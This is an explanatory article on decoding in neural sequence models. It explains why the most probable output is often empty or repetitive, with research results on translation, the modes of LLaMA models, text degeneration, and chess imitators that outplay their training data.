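# When the Most Probable Output Is Bad and When It Beats the Demonstrators: Degenerate Text and Game-Playing Imitators

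## What does it mean to choose a model's most probable output?

A generative sequence model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a probability to each sequence of symbols it could produce, such as a sentence, a piece of code or the moves of a chess game. Developers fit this probability distribution to examples made by people. Decoding is the step that uses the distribution to produce a sentence or move. The most obvious decoding rule is to choose the most probable output.

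Choosing the most probable output gave bad results in one experiment and good results in another. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) took a network trained to translate English into German and searched for its most probable translation of each of 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue records of games from the chess website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. When the networks almost always played their most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

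Both kinds of network learned by imitation. Knowing what their probabilities measure and how a decoder uses them helps explain why favoring probable outputs can make one network's text degenerate but improve the other's play.

### How a sequence model assigns probability

The model works on tokens, the units into which software splits the data. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Stahlberg and Byrne used a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 word pieces. Zhang and colleagues wrote chess games as text with a vocabulary of 32 characters, so even one move takes several tokens.

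Given an input x (a source sentence, a prompt, the game so far) and the tokens already written, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The chain rule of probability then yields the probability of a complete output y with n tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

This factorisation is exact, since any distribution over sequences can be factorised this way. The left-to-right order is a convention. Stahlberg (2019) points out in *Neural Machine Translation* that a right-to-left product would be equally correct.

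The last factor is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the output as finished. This token is possible at every step, including the first, so an output can be empty. An empty output consists of the end token alone, and its probability is the single factor P(end | x). Each factor is below 1, so every added token lowers the running product. Programmers usually add the logarithms of the factors instead, because the products quickly become too small to handle.

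The end token also affects whether the probabilities add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings and gives an example that fails this definition. In the example, neither the letter a nor the end token can follow the letter b. Once b appears, the string continues forever, so every finite string containing b has probability zero, and the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 1.

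### What training makes the probabilities measure

Developers fit these factors by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network's parameters to make the training examples as probable as possible. In practice, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P(next token | everything before it) over the data. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the target at each position gives probability 1 to the token in the reference text and 0 to all others. An equally suitable synonym therefore gets the same target probability as a nonsensical token.

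Over many examples, these all-or-nothing targets average out into frequencies. Suppose a context occurs 100 times in the data, followed 60 times by token u and 40 times by token v. If the model assigns probability q to u and 1 − q to v, the log-likelihood of these examples is 60 log q + 40 log(1 − q). The derivative, 60/q − 40/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6. So the best fit is the observed frequency, and it would still be 0.6 if v were a much better choice than u.

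*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the general result that maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is the sum over all outputs of P_data × log(P_data / P_model). The divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. On this account, high probability "means typical, not correct".

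Zhang and colleagues work out what a perfect imitator would do when trained on a group of demonstrators, the people or programs whose behaviour forms the data. If k demonstrators contribute equally, the imitator reproduces their average, (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x), where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i does y in situation x. If a fifth of the players would give away their queen in some position, the imitator assigns that blunder a probability of one fifth. Zhang and colleagues judge the quality of moves with a separate reward function, r(x, y), which does not appear in the training loss.

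Actual networks only approximate this, because they are trained on limited data and no network can represent every distribution. The softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, also never gives an exact zero, so even absurd tokens keep a little probability. Chatbots are usually trained further on human preferences, after which their probabilities no longer simply follow the frequencies in a body of text.

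Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, give the usual reason for choosing the most probable output: training maximises the probability of the sequences in the training set, so people maximise probability again when they use the model. But training adjusts the parameters to make a given set of sequences more probable, while decoding searches for the most probable sequence with the parameters fixed. A model can therefore fit its data very well even if its most probable output is poor. Expecting that output to be good requires the further assumption that the model gives higher probability to higher-quality text, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

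### Searching for the most probable output

The single output with the highest probability is the mode of the distribution. Searching for it is also called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, because P(y | x) can be read as the posterior probability of an output y given the input x. Finding the mode is hard because there are too many outputs to compare. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so most systems take shortcuts.

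Greedy decoding is the crudest shortcut. At each step, the decoder adds the most probable next token to the output, and it never revises its earlier choices.

Beam search keeps k partial outputs at a time, where k is the beam size. At each step, the decoder extends each one by every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by their probability so far, and keeps the top k. Beam search with k = 1 is greedy decoding. As k grows without limit, the search becomes exhaustive and finds the mode.

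Greedy decoding can miss the mode, the most probable complete sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten possible continuations, each with probability 0.1. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and some others share the remaining 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and ends up with a sequence of probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The mode begins with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam search of size 2 finds it because it keeps both A and B after the first step. The outputs beginning with A are still more probable as a group, but their total probability of 0.6 is divided among ten sequences.

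Translation researchers call this the garden-path problem, where the decoder picks a token that is probable at that step but later reaches a point where no continuation is very probable. A wider beam makes the problem less common but does not eliminate it. According to Stahlberg, beam search can even return a less probable output than greedy decoding. This happens when the greedy path drops out of the beam partway through and the paths that replaced it turn out to have only improbable continuations. Many implementations also divide the log-probability by the length of the output to avoid favoring short outputs merely for their length, which means they no longer search for the most probable output.

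### Sampling, temperature and top-p

A decoder can sample an output without any search. It draws the first token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, then draws each later token the same way, given the tokens before it, until it draws the end-of-sequence token. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) uses the technical name, ancestral sampling. By the chain rule, the probabilities of the separate draws multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so sampling produces each complete output with exactly the probability the model assigns it. In the example above, the mode appears in 36% of draws and some sequence beginning with A in 60%. Greedy decoding also works one token at a time, but choosing the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable sequence.

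Plain sampling is weak because there are so many unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at every step. The chance of drawing 500 tokens without an implausible one is then 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. After a bad draw, the rest of the text has to continue from it. Temperature and top-p sampling are two ways to shift probability towards the likelier tokens before the draw.

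To apply a temperature τ, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Dividing the network's raw scores by τ before the softmax has the same effect. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower values favour the tokens that were already probable, and near τ = 0 the decoder almost always picks the top one. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even.

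Suppose a model gives three moves in a chess position the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each move is one token for simplicity. At τ = 0.5, each probability is squared, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At τ = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the first move's probability rises above 0.99.

| Temperature τ | First move | Second move | Third move |
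|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

The order of the moves is the same in every row. If the most common move in a position is a mistake, a low temperature makes the mistake nearly certain.

Ordinary temperature scaling acts on one token at a time, so with τ near 0 it reproduces greedy decoding and would choose A in the earlier example. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) therefore classes it as a local method. The paper distinguishes it from global methods, which raise the probability of whole sequences to a power and would favour the sequence through B.

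Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed under the name nucleus sampling, removes the less probable tokens. The decoder keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. With p = 0.8, only the first two of the three chess moves remain, with probabilities 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The size of the set depends on the context. It may contain a single word when that word is almost certain, or hundreds when many words are plausible. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number k in every context. Temperature removes no tokens, so even the worst move keeps some chance at any τ above 0.

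### Three meanings of "best"

People can easily start calling a model's top output its "best" output, but "best" can mean at least three things here.

The most probable output is a property of the model, so anyone with the network and enough computing time could work it out without asking a reader to judge it or playing a game.

Human-likeness measures how closely a model's outputs resemble the demonstrators', and it applies better to collections of outputs than to single ones. Any one chess move may be a move that people play, but a thousand human-like games should also have the same variety and share of blunders as a thousand human games. If training had succeeded perfectly, no decoding method could beat plain sampling by this standard, because plain sampling would reproduce the data's distribution. Holtzman and colleagues apply a looser version of the standard to text. They argue that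 a good decoding method should produce text about as probable under the model as human text is, so they count much more probable text as a failure, along with much less probable text.

Users usually care about success at the task, such as winning chess games, conveying the source's meaning in good German, or getting the right answer in mathematics. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) writes this success as the user's "acceptability" function. This function is normally unknown, so a decoder has to optimise a proxy for it, and the model's own probability is one candidate. Zenn and Geiping treat the question of when probability is a good proxy as open. They compare sequence probability with correctness at several levels, from a single prompt to a choice between decoding methods.

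An empty translation can be a model's most probable output, even though hardly any translator would submit one and it tells the reader nothing. A chess model sampled at low temperature also behaves unlike its human demonstrators, who vary their moves more and blunder more often, but it wins more games than they do, possibly because it blunders less.

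## What is the most probable translation when it is actually found?

A beam search with a larger beam usually finds a more probable translation. In statistical translation, which neural networks replaced, a larger beam usually gave better translations too, though with diminishing returns. In neural systems, too large a beam makes translations worse. With the networks that the University of Edinburgh built for a 2016 translation competition, quality peaked at a beam size of 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian, then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the output made the decline milder but did not stop it.

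Researchers call this decline the beam search curse. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) proposes several new ways to rescore the candidates. Cohen and Beck's *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* reports that wider beams find more probable outputs that tend to score worse in summarisation and image captioning as well as translation.

A bad translation could come from a search error, where the decoder fails to find the mode (the most probable translation), or from a model error, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Beam search alone cannot separate the two, because even a very wide beam may miss the mode, and there is no way to tell from the result how far away the mode is. Stahlberg and Byrne separated them by building a search that always finds the mode.

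### A search that always finds the mode

There are too many possible translations to score each one, but a search can rule out almost all of them without scoring them. Every added token lowers the probability, so a partial translation is always more probable than any of its continuations. Once the search has found a complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable than the complete one, along with all its continuations.

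The procedure of Stahlberg and Byrne has five steps:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and keep the log-probability of its output as a lower bound, γ. The mode must score at least this much.
2. Start from an empty prefix and try every token in the vocabulary as the next one, adding its log-probability to the total. Try the end-of-sequence token first.
3. If the total falls below γ, abandon that branch. Otherwise move one token deeper and repeat step 2 from there.
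4. If a branch reaches the end token with a total above γ, store that translation as the best so far and raise γ to its score.
5. When no branches are left, the stored translation is the mode.

This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before turning to the next. Trying the end token first doesn't change the answer, but it often raises γ early, and a higher γ removes more branches.

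Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, illustrates the pruning with a search that has found a complete translation of probability 0.0002. If the end token has probability 0.0005 at the first step, the empty translation becomes the best so far, and the bound rises to 0.0005. The search keeps a first word with probability 0.3. If the second word has probability 0.01, the pair has probability 0.003, and the search keeps it too. If the third has probability 0.1, the total drops to 0.0003, which is below the bound, so the search discards every sentence that begins with those three words.

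In the worst case, the search meets the translations in ascending order of probability, so the bound never rules anything out and the search has to go through everything. The search is much faster on trained translation models. Yoshida reports that Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar could usually find the mode after visiting fewer than a million partial translations. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, timed the method on samples of 100 sentences. Beam search took 453 seconds on average and exact search took 8,064, about 18 times as long. That is too slow for a translation service but feasible for an experiment.

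### More than half of the modes were empty

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on the smaller "base" version of the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They scored the translations with BLEU, the most common automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU measures what proportion of the single words, pairs, triples and quadruples of words in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of these four proportions over the whole test set. If the output is shorter in total than the reference, BLEU multiplies this mean by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c the output length. Scores run from 0 to 100. A good translation in different words can get a low score, so BLEU is more useful for comparing decoders on the same test set than as an absolute grade.

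| Decoder | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The decoder that always found the mode produced almost nothing of value, while the two that often missed it produced usable German. Beam search with a beam size of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it missed the mode on every sentence whose mode was empty. Its remaining misses, about 6% of all sentences, were on sentences whose mode contained words.

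The table also explains the beam search curse. A wider beam makes fewer search errors, and those errors had kept the decoder from finding bad translations to which the model gives high probability. Search errors fall slowly as the beam widens. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that a standard translation network needs the right number of search errors to work well, which they call "highly unsatisfactory" from a modelling point of view.

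Beam search with a beam of 100 can miss the shortest output of all, the empty translation, because it compares only partial translations of the same length. At the first step, it compares the empty translation with the most likely first words. In the Chinese-English model that Yoshida examined, the empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, too low to stay in the beam. The surviving translations become less probable with each word, and many eventually fall below 1 in 10,000, but by then the search has already dropped the empty translation.

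Yoshida points out that a small change would fix this. The network already computes the probability of the end token after each partial translation, so the decoder could treat every partial translation as a finished candidate without extra computation. Even a beam of size 1 would then return the empty translation whenever it was the mode. Nobody makes this change because nobody wants that result. In practice, then, people who use beam search already aren't looking for the most probable output.

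Even the most probable translation can have a low probability. Yan and colleagues extended the exact search to return the ten most probable translations, and printed them for an English question about whether two lights so close together were intentional or just a silly mistake. The empty translation came first, with a log-probability of −9.04, or about 1 in 8,400. A complete and sensible German sentence came second, with −10.13, or about 1 in 25,000. The sixth was a fragment containing only "two lights so close together?" The empty translation was about three times as probable as the most probable complete translation, but someone sampling from the model would have to draw thousands of translations to see it once.

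### Differences between networks and between sentences

The share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty varied a good deal between networks. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the test with three other systems from a 2018 entry to WMT, an annual translation competition.

| Network | Empty modes | Beam 10 missed the mode | BLEU with beam 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-Base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
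| LSTM (recurrent) | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| SliceNet (convolutional) | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| Transformer-Big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |

Three different designs gave the empty translation the highest probability for at least 40% of sentences, so the problem is not specific to one architecture. The large Transformer translated best of the four models and had the fewest sentences for which the empty translation was most probable. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the competition systems also differed from the base model in other ways.

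Yan and colleagues varied one thing at a time. Their base Transformer, trained on an older English-German dataset, had an empty translation as its most probable output for 64.7% of the test sentences. Doubling the width of its internal layers lowered that share to 44.7%, and tripling the number of layers that read the source sentence lowered it to 53.6%. Changes to the training mattered more. Label smoothing is a common technique that takes a little of the target probability (10% in this case) from the correct token and spreads it over the vocabulary. Without it, the share fell to 34.9%. Keeping label smoothing but adding machine translations of the training sentences to the training data lowered the share to 0.93%.

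Yan and colleagues warn against treating a figure below 1% as a cure, because the mode is only one output, and two models whose modes are empty equally often can have very different outputs just below them. They therefore took each model's ten most probable translations and compared the model's ranking with scores from COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that agreed well with their human raters. For standard Transformers, the ranking was about as good as a random shuffle. The model trained with the added machine translations did better than chance but still ranked many translations wrongly. The standard models did beat chance when ranking a broad random sample of translations, so their probabilities could roughly separate good translations from bad ones, but not among the most probable translations, where a search for the mode ends up.

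In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, and almost always for those of more than 40 tokens. This may be because a long sentence usually has many more acceptable translations than a short one.

### Forcing the translation to be long enough

To rule out empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne searched again, requiring the output to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. Many of the new most probable translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so they were truncated instead of empty. The model's probabilities favoured short outputs in general, and the empty translation was the extreme case.

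Next they fixed the length completely. Exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, when it had to match the length of the beam-10 translation, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human reference. The second condition is only a diagnostic, since a real system doesn't have the reference. Among translations of a suitable length, the most probable one was about as good as anything beam search found, so exact search did badly without the constraint because it was comparing translations of different lengths.

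These scores are higher than the 30.3 in the main experiment because they come from a different set of sentences. A length constraint lowers the bound γ, which leaves far more branches to explore, and Stahlberg and Byrne dropped any sentence that took more than a day of processor time. This left 48.3% of the test set for the fixed-length tests and 73.0% for the minimum-length test. The dropped sentences were probably the long ones, on which the mode does worst.

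Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation (dividing the log-probability by the output's length) on the same 48.3%. Exact search is possible because an extra token can never raise the log-probability, but it can raise the normalised score. They therefore kept a separate bound for every output length. Each bound is the beam-10 translation's average log-probability per token multiplied by that length, which gives the total log-probability that a translation of that length must beat.

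| BLEU (relative length) | Beam, size 10 | Beam, size 30 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 37.0 (1.00) | 36.7 (0.98) | 27.2 (0.74) |
| With normalisation | 36.3 (1.03) | 36.3 (1.04) | 36.4 (1.03) |

The relative length is the total length of the output divided by that of the reference. At 0.74, the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 1/0.74), or about 0.70, so the score of 27.2 would be about 39 without the penalty. The words that unnormalised exact search produced therefore matched the references at least as well as those from beam search, and its score was lower because its output was shorter than the references.

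Normalised exact search still scored below the 37.0 that plain beam search reached, and Stahlberg and Byrne take this as a sign that normalisation does not repair the model. But the gap is only 0.6 points, and with normalisation the scores on these sentences no longer fell as the search became more thorough. This may not hold for longer sentences or other networks, since the Edinburgh systems kept getting worse with wide beams even after normalisation.

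### The modes of language models

The same search works on any model that generates one token at a time, not just translation models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used it to find the modes of five models. One was a Chinese-English translation model. Another was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained further on five-sentence stories and then used to complete stories from their first four sentences. The other three had seven billion parameters each. They were LLaMA-7B, a base model trained only to continue text, and Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers trained further on instructions and conversations.

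Searching models of this size required a way to save memory. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and the searches in the LLaMA models went hundreds of tokens deep. Keeping a full copy of these results at every level of the search takes memory that grows with the square of the depth. Yoshida and colleagues noticed that the search often follows a single path without branching, so they stored only one token's results at each level and rebuilt the full set when the search returned to try a second branch. On an unbranched path, memory then grows only in proportion to the depth.

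| Model | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation model | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 trained on stories | 1,571 stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 prompts | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | the same 1,000 prompts | 16% |
| Guanaco | the same 1,000 prompts | 7.7% |

The first row confirms Stahlberg and Byrne's result with a different model, source language and test set. (The 57.7% matches their rate of search errors by coincidence.) The story model extends the result to a task outside translation, where the right answer was a single short sentence.

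The 70.7% figure for LLaMA-7B might be quite different for the kind of text that it learned to continue. Yoshida and colleagues gave this base model questions and requests in Alpaca's training format, which it had never learned to follow. Alpaca and Guanaco received prompts in their own training formats, which is a fairer test. Their extra training data always contained a full response, yet an empty response was still the most probable one for 160 of the 1,000 prompts with Alpaca and 77 with Guanaco.

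An empty answer was still very unlikely in absolute terms. Its typical probability (the geometric mean over the prompts) was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA, 1 in 55,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. Someone chatting with Guanaco at ordinary sampling settings would probably never see one.

The LLaMA models also had bad modes that weren't empty:

- For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a short marker meaning "no output".
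- Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt. The most probable answer to "How should I learn guitar?" was the single word "guitar".
- LLaMA's mode was often the whole prompt over again. One prompt announced the arrival of a new puppy and asked the family to keep the cats away from it, and the most probable response was the same announcement, word for word.

A rule against short outputs would not catch the copied announcement, which is as long as many proper answers.

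Many modes were fine. The translation model's mode for one Chinese sentence was "Fortunately, they passed safely." For a story in which a woman's boyfriend had just got down on one knee, the story model's mode was "He asked her to marry him!" When asked for Google's email service, LLaMA named Gmail. Yoshida and colleagues report that the non-empty modes were often of high quality, and that for translation and stories, empty outputs seemed to be the only degenerate ones. One of their randomly chosen examples looks like an exception. The Chinese sentence says that the year should be 2014 rather than 2013, but its most probable translation was "Rather than 2013."

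A fluent mode can also be false. When asked for the first British instrumental to top the American charts, both Alpaca and Guanaco gave the highest probability to "Apache" by The Shadows, but the reference answer was "Telstar" by The Tornados. Exact search finds a model's most probable output but doesn't add knowledge the model lacks.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot has an empty mode. Stahlberg and Byrne's translation networks date from 2018 and 2019, and the newest models measured, the LLaMA family, date from 2023. Even then, Yoshida and colleagues lacked the computing resources to search the largest publicly available models. Training can also change the rate of empty modes a great deal without changing the network's size. Further training lowered LLaMA's rate from 70.7% to 16% in one case and 7.7% in another, although it also made the prompt format familiar.

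## What happens to open-ended text as its probability rises?

In open-ended generation, such as continuing a story or a news report, the text can go in many directions, whereas a translation has to say what the source sentence says. As in translation, the most probable outputs are often bad, but here they usually repeat themselves rather than stop too early.

Holtzman and colleagues made this failure widely known with an invented news item about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model with about 770 million parameters, continue the item using beam search with a beam size of 32. The continuation began sensibly, with a study in a scientific journal and researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, but then repeated the university's name over and over. With a beam size of 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped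 right after the prompt, giving the same empty output that exact search finds for many translations.

### Human writing is much less probable than a loop

Holtzman and colleagues then had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method and compared them with the real text of such documents. They measured probability by perplexity, which is exp(−(1/n) × log P(y | x)) for an output of n tokens. A perplexity of 12 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was 1 in 12, so a lower perplexity means more probable text. The researchers also counted the passages that ended in a loop, which is a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row.

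| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, τ = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, τ = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The typical token had a probability of two thirds in a greedy passage and about 1 in 12 in human text. Over 200 tokens, that difference makes the greedy passage about 10¹⁸³ times as probable as the human one. Search errors therefore cannot explain the loops, because the model gives repetitive text far more probability than human text, and a better search would not lead back to human writing. Beam search looped less often than greedy decoding, but this is only weak evidence in its favour. Holtzman and colleagues found fewer loops as the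 beam widened and attributed this largely to shorter outputs.

Text can also be too improbable. Plain sampling almost never looped, but its text had nearly twice the perplexity of human text. Its continuation of the unicorn story drifted into nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Top-p sampling produced text with the perplexity closest to that of human text.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is improbable because people avoid stating the obvious, an idea they take from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A word the reader could easily predict adds little, so writers keep choosing less predictable ones. If this is right, training larger models in the same way should not make the most probable text good, because the problem comes from human language and not from a weakness of GPT-2.

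Newer models also rank many of the words people choose low. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, and looked up each token's rank in the model's predictions. The median rank was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, because writers mostly used one of the model's top choices and occasionally a word from far down the list. About 18% of the tokens ranked outside the top 10, so top-k sampling with k = 10 could not have produced them.

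In a separate test on three GPT-2 models, the same cutoff excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". The difference fits Grice's idea, since content words carry most of the information. But it would also happen if writers weren't trying to avoid the obvious and just had more nouns than prepositions to choose from.

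Garcés Arias and colleagues also report human ratings of text quality from an earlier study (n = 300), on a scale from 1 to 5. Human text averaged 3.26, contrastive search 2.30 and beam search 2.00. Contrastive search chooses among the most probable tokens but penalises those that would make the text repetitive. Its low score suggests that suppressing repetition is not enough to make highly probable text good, although beam search and contrastive search differ in too many ways for the ratings to isolate the effect of probability.

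### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes across the whole range of probability, whereas comparing decoding methods covers only a few points in it. They picked 100 continuations with widely varying log-probabilities and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Averaged over groups of five continuations with similar log-probabilities, the ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap.

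One of their prompts is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that has started the 2015 season 4-0 under a new head coach, and it ends mid-sentence with "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". In a continuation with a log-probability of −74, Ryan had the team afloat, and the text then discussed one of its defenders. A much more probable continuation, at −14, put the team "in the thick of the NFC South race" and then repeated the prompt's opening sentence word for word. A far less probable continuation of a different prompt, at −229, consisted of gibberish and a garbled email address.

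In translation, the most probable outputs were bad largely because they were short, so length might also explain the fall in ratings here. In their main study, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues made every continuation exactly 30 tokens long. They do not separately state the length of the 100 continuations behind the curve, but the examples they print are all about 30 tokens long and most break off mid-sentence. If all 100 had 30 tokens, length cannot explain the fall.

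Because the length is fixed at 30 tokens, these numbers can also be compared with the perplexities above. Assuming natural logarithms, the sensible continuation has a perplexity of exp(74/30), or about 11.8, and the repetitive one about 1.6. These are close to the 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy decoding that Holtzman and colleagues measured on nearly the same model. The turning point is at a perplexity of about 6.9, so raters seem to have liked text somewhat more probable than human writing, but not as probable as repetitive text.

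The turning point is approximate, because the curve has just 20 points and the right value depends on the prompt. When the team used −58 as an upper limit in their own decoder, selective sampling, the decoder discarded almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. Individual judgments were also noisy. When five people compared the same pairs of continuations in a follow-up, their agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

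More evidence supports the rising side of the curve. The main study collected over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 continuations. Plain sampling received the worst ratings, and ratings generally improved as the decoder favoured probable tokens more strongly. But a loop has little room to develop in 30 tokens, so a setting that does well in such a test could still produce endless repetition in a longer text.

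### How a loop keeps going

Repetition is probable because a language model uses the earlier text to predict what comes next. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made another more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*.

The researchers trained a Transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles containing over 100 million words. Whole sentences almost never repeat back to back in these articles (the rate is 0.02%), so the model had seen very few examples of this. The researchers then repeated a sentence 100 times and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token in each copy. With the sentence "I love oranges", for instance, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".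 They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen words.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even in the random strings. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

Under greedy decoding, this leads to a loop in four steps:

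1. The decoder writes a sentence made of highly probable tokens, which is the kind of sentence that shows the strongest effect.
2. At the start of a new sentence, the earlier sentence is already in the context and its tokens have become more probable. If they are now the most probable tokens, the decoder writes the sentence again.
3. The context now contains two copies, so a third copy is more probable than the second one was.
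4. Each new copy helps to keep the copied tokens in first place, so the decoder has no way out and the text repeats until it reaches the length limit.

Sampling can leave a loop because it sometimes draws a different token. Suppose the repeated sentence has 15 tokens and the next token of the copy always has a probability of 0.99. Plain sampling then completes another copy with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and writes about six more copies on average before it breaks off. At τ = 0.5, if one other token holds the remaining 1%, the probability of the copied token rises to about 0.9999 and the average rises to about 650 copies. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling also helps because the sentences it produces are less probable to begin with, which makes the effect of repetition weaker.

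A model learns to repeat sentences even when the articles it was trained on hardly ever do. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. Copying is often correct, since names and set phrases recur throughout a document. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) finds that the proportion of repetitive words in the training data strongly influences how much a model's output degenerates.

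Further training can weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues built artificial documents that repeat one sentence many times and trained the model to give each token a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. If the fraction is one half, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should get 0.4 in the next. The model then looped much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Imitating human text well therefore doesn't require a model to loop, even if Holtzman and colleagues are right that the most probable text will always be dull.

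### Nonsense with a good perplexity

Models are good at predicting copies, so even nonsense can become probable if it repeats. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) use this to criticise a common test of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually cannot compute the exact probabilities these models give to text, so they score the samples with GPT-2 Large and report the perplexity.

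Franca and Tong wrote a generator called Periodic-400 that needs no training. It repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text in order of frequency, beginning ", the. to of and a in". Its output has a perplexity of 19.6, not far from the 17.1 of real web text and better than 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison. The usual check for repetition, which measures how varied the tokens within a passage are, misses this repetition because 400 different tokens is more than a normal passage of this length contains.

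Copying probably accounts for most of this score. The passages are 1,024 tokens long, so they contain the list about two and a half times. If GPT-2 predicted every repeated token with certainty, an overall perplexity of 19.6 would mean a perplexity of about 2,000 on the first pass through the list, which is closer to what one would expect for nonsense. Another generator, which draws 512 tokens at random and repeats them once, scored 40.8, better than seven of the trained models.

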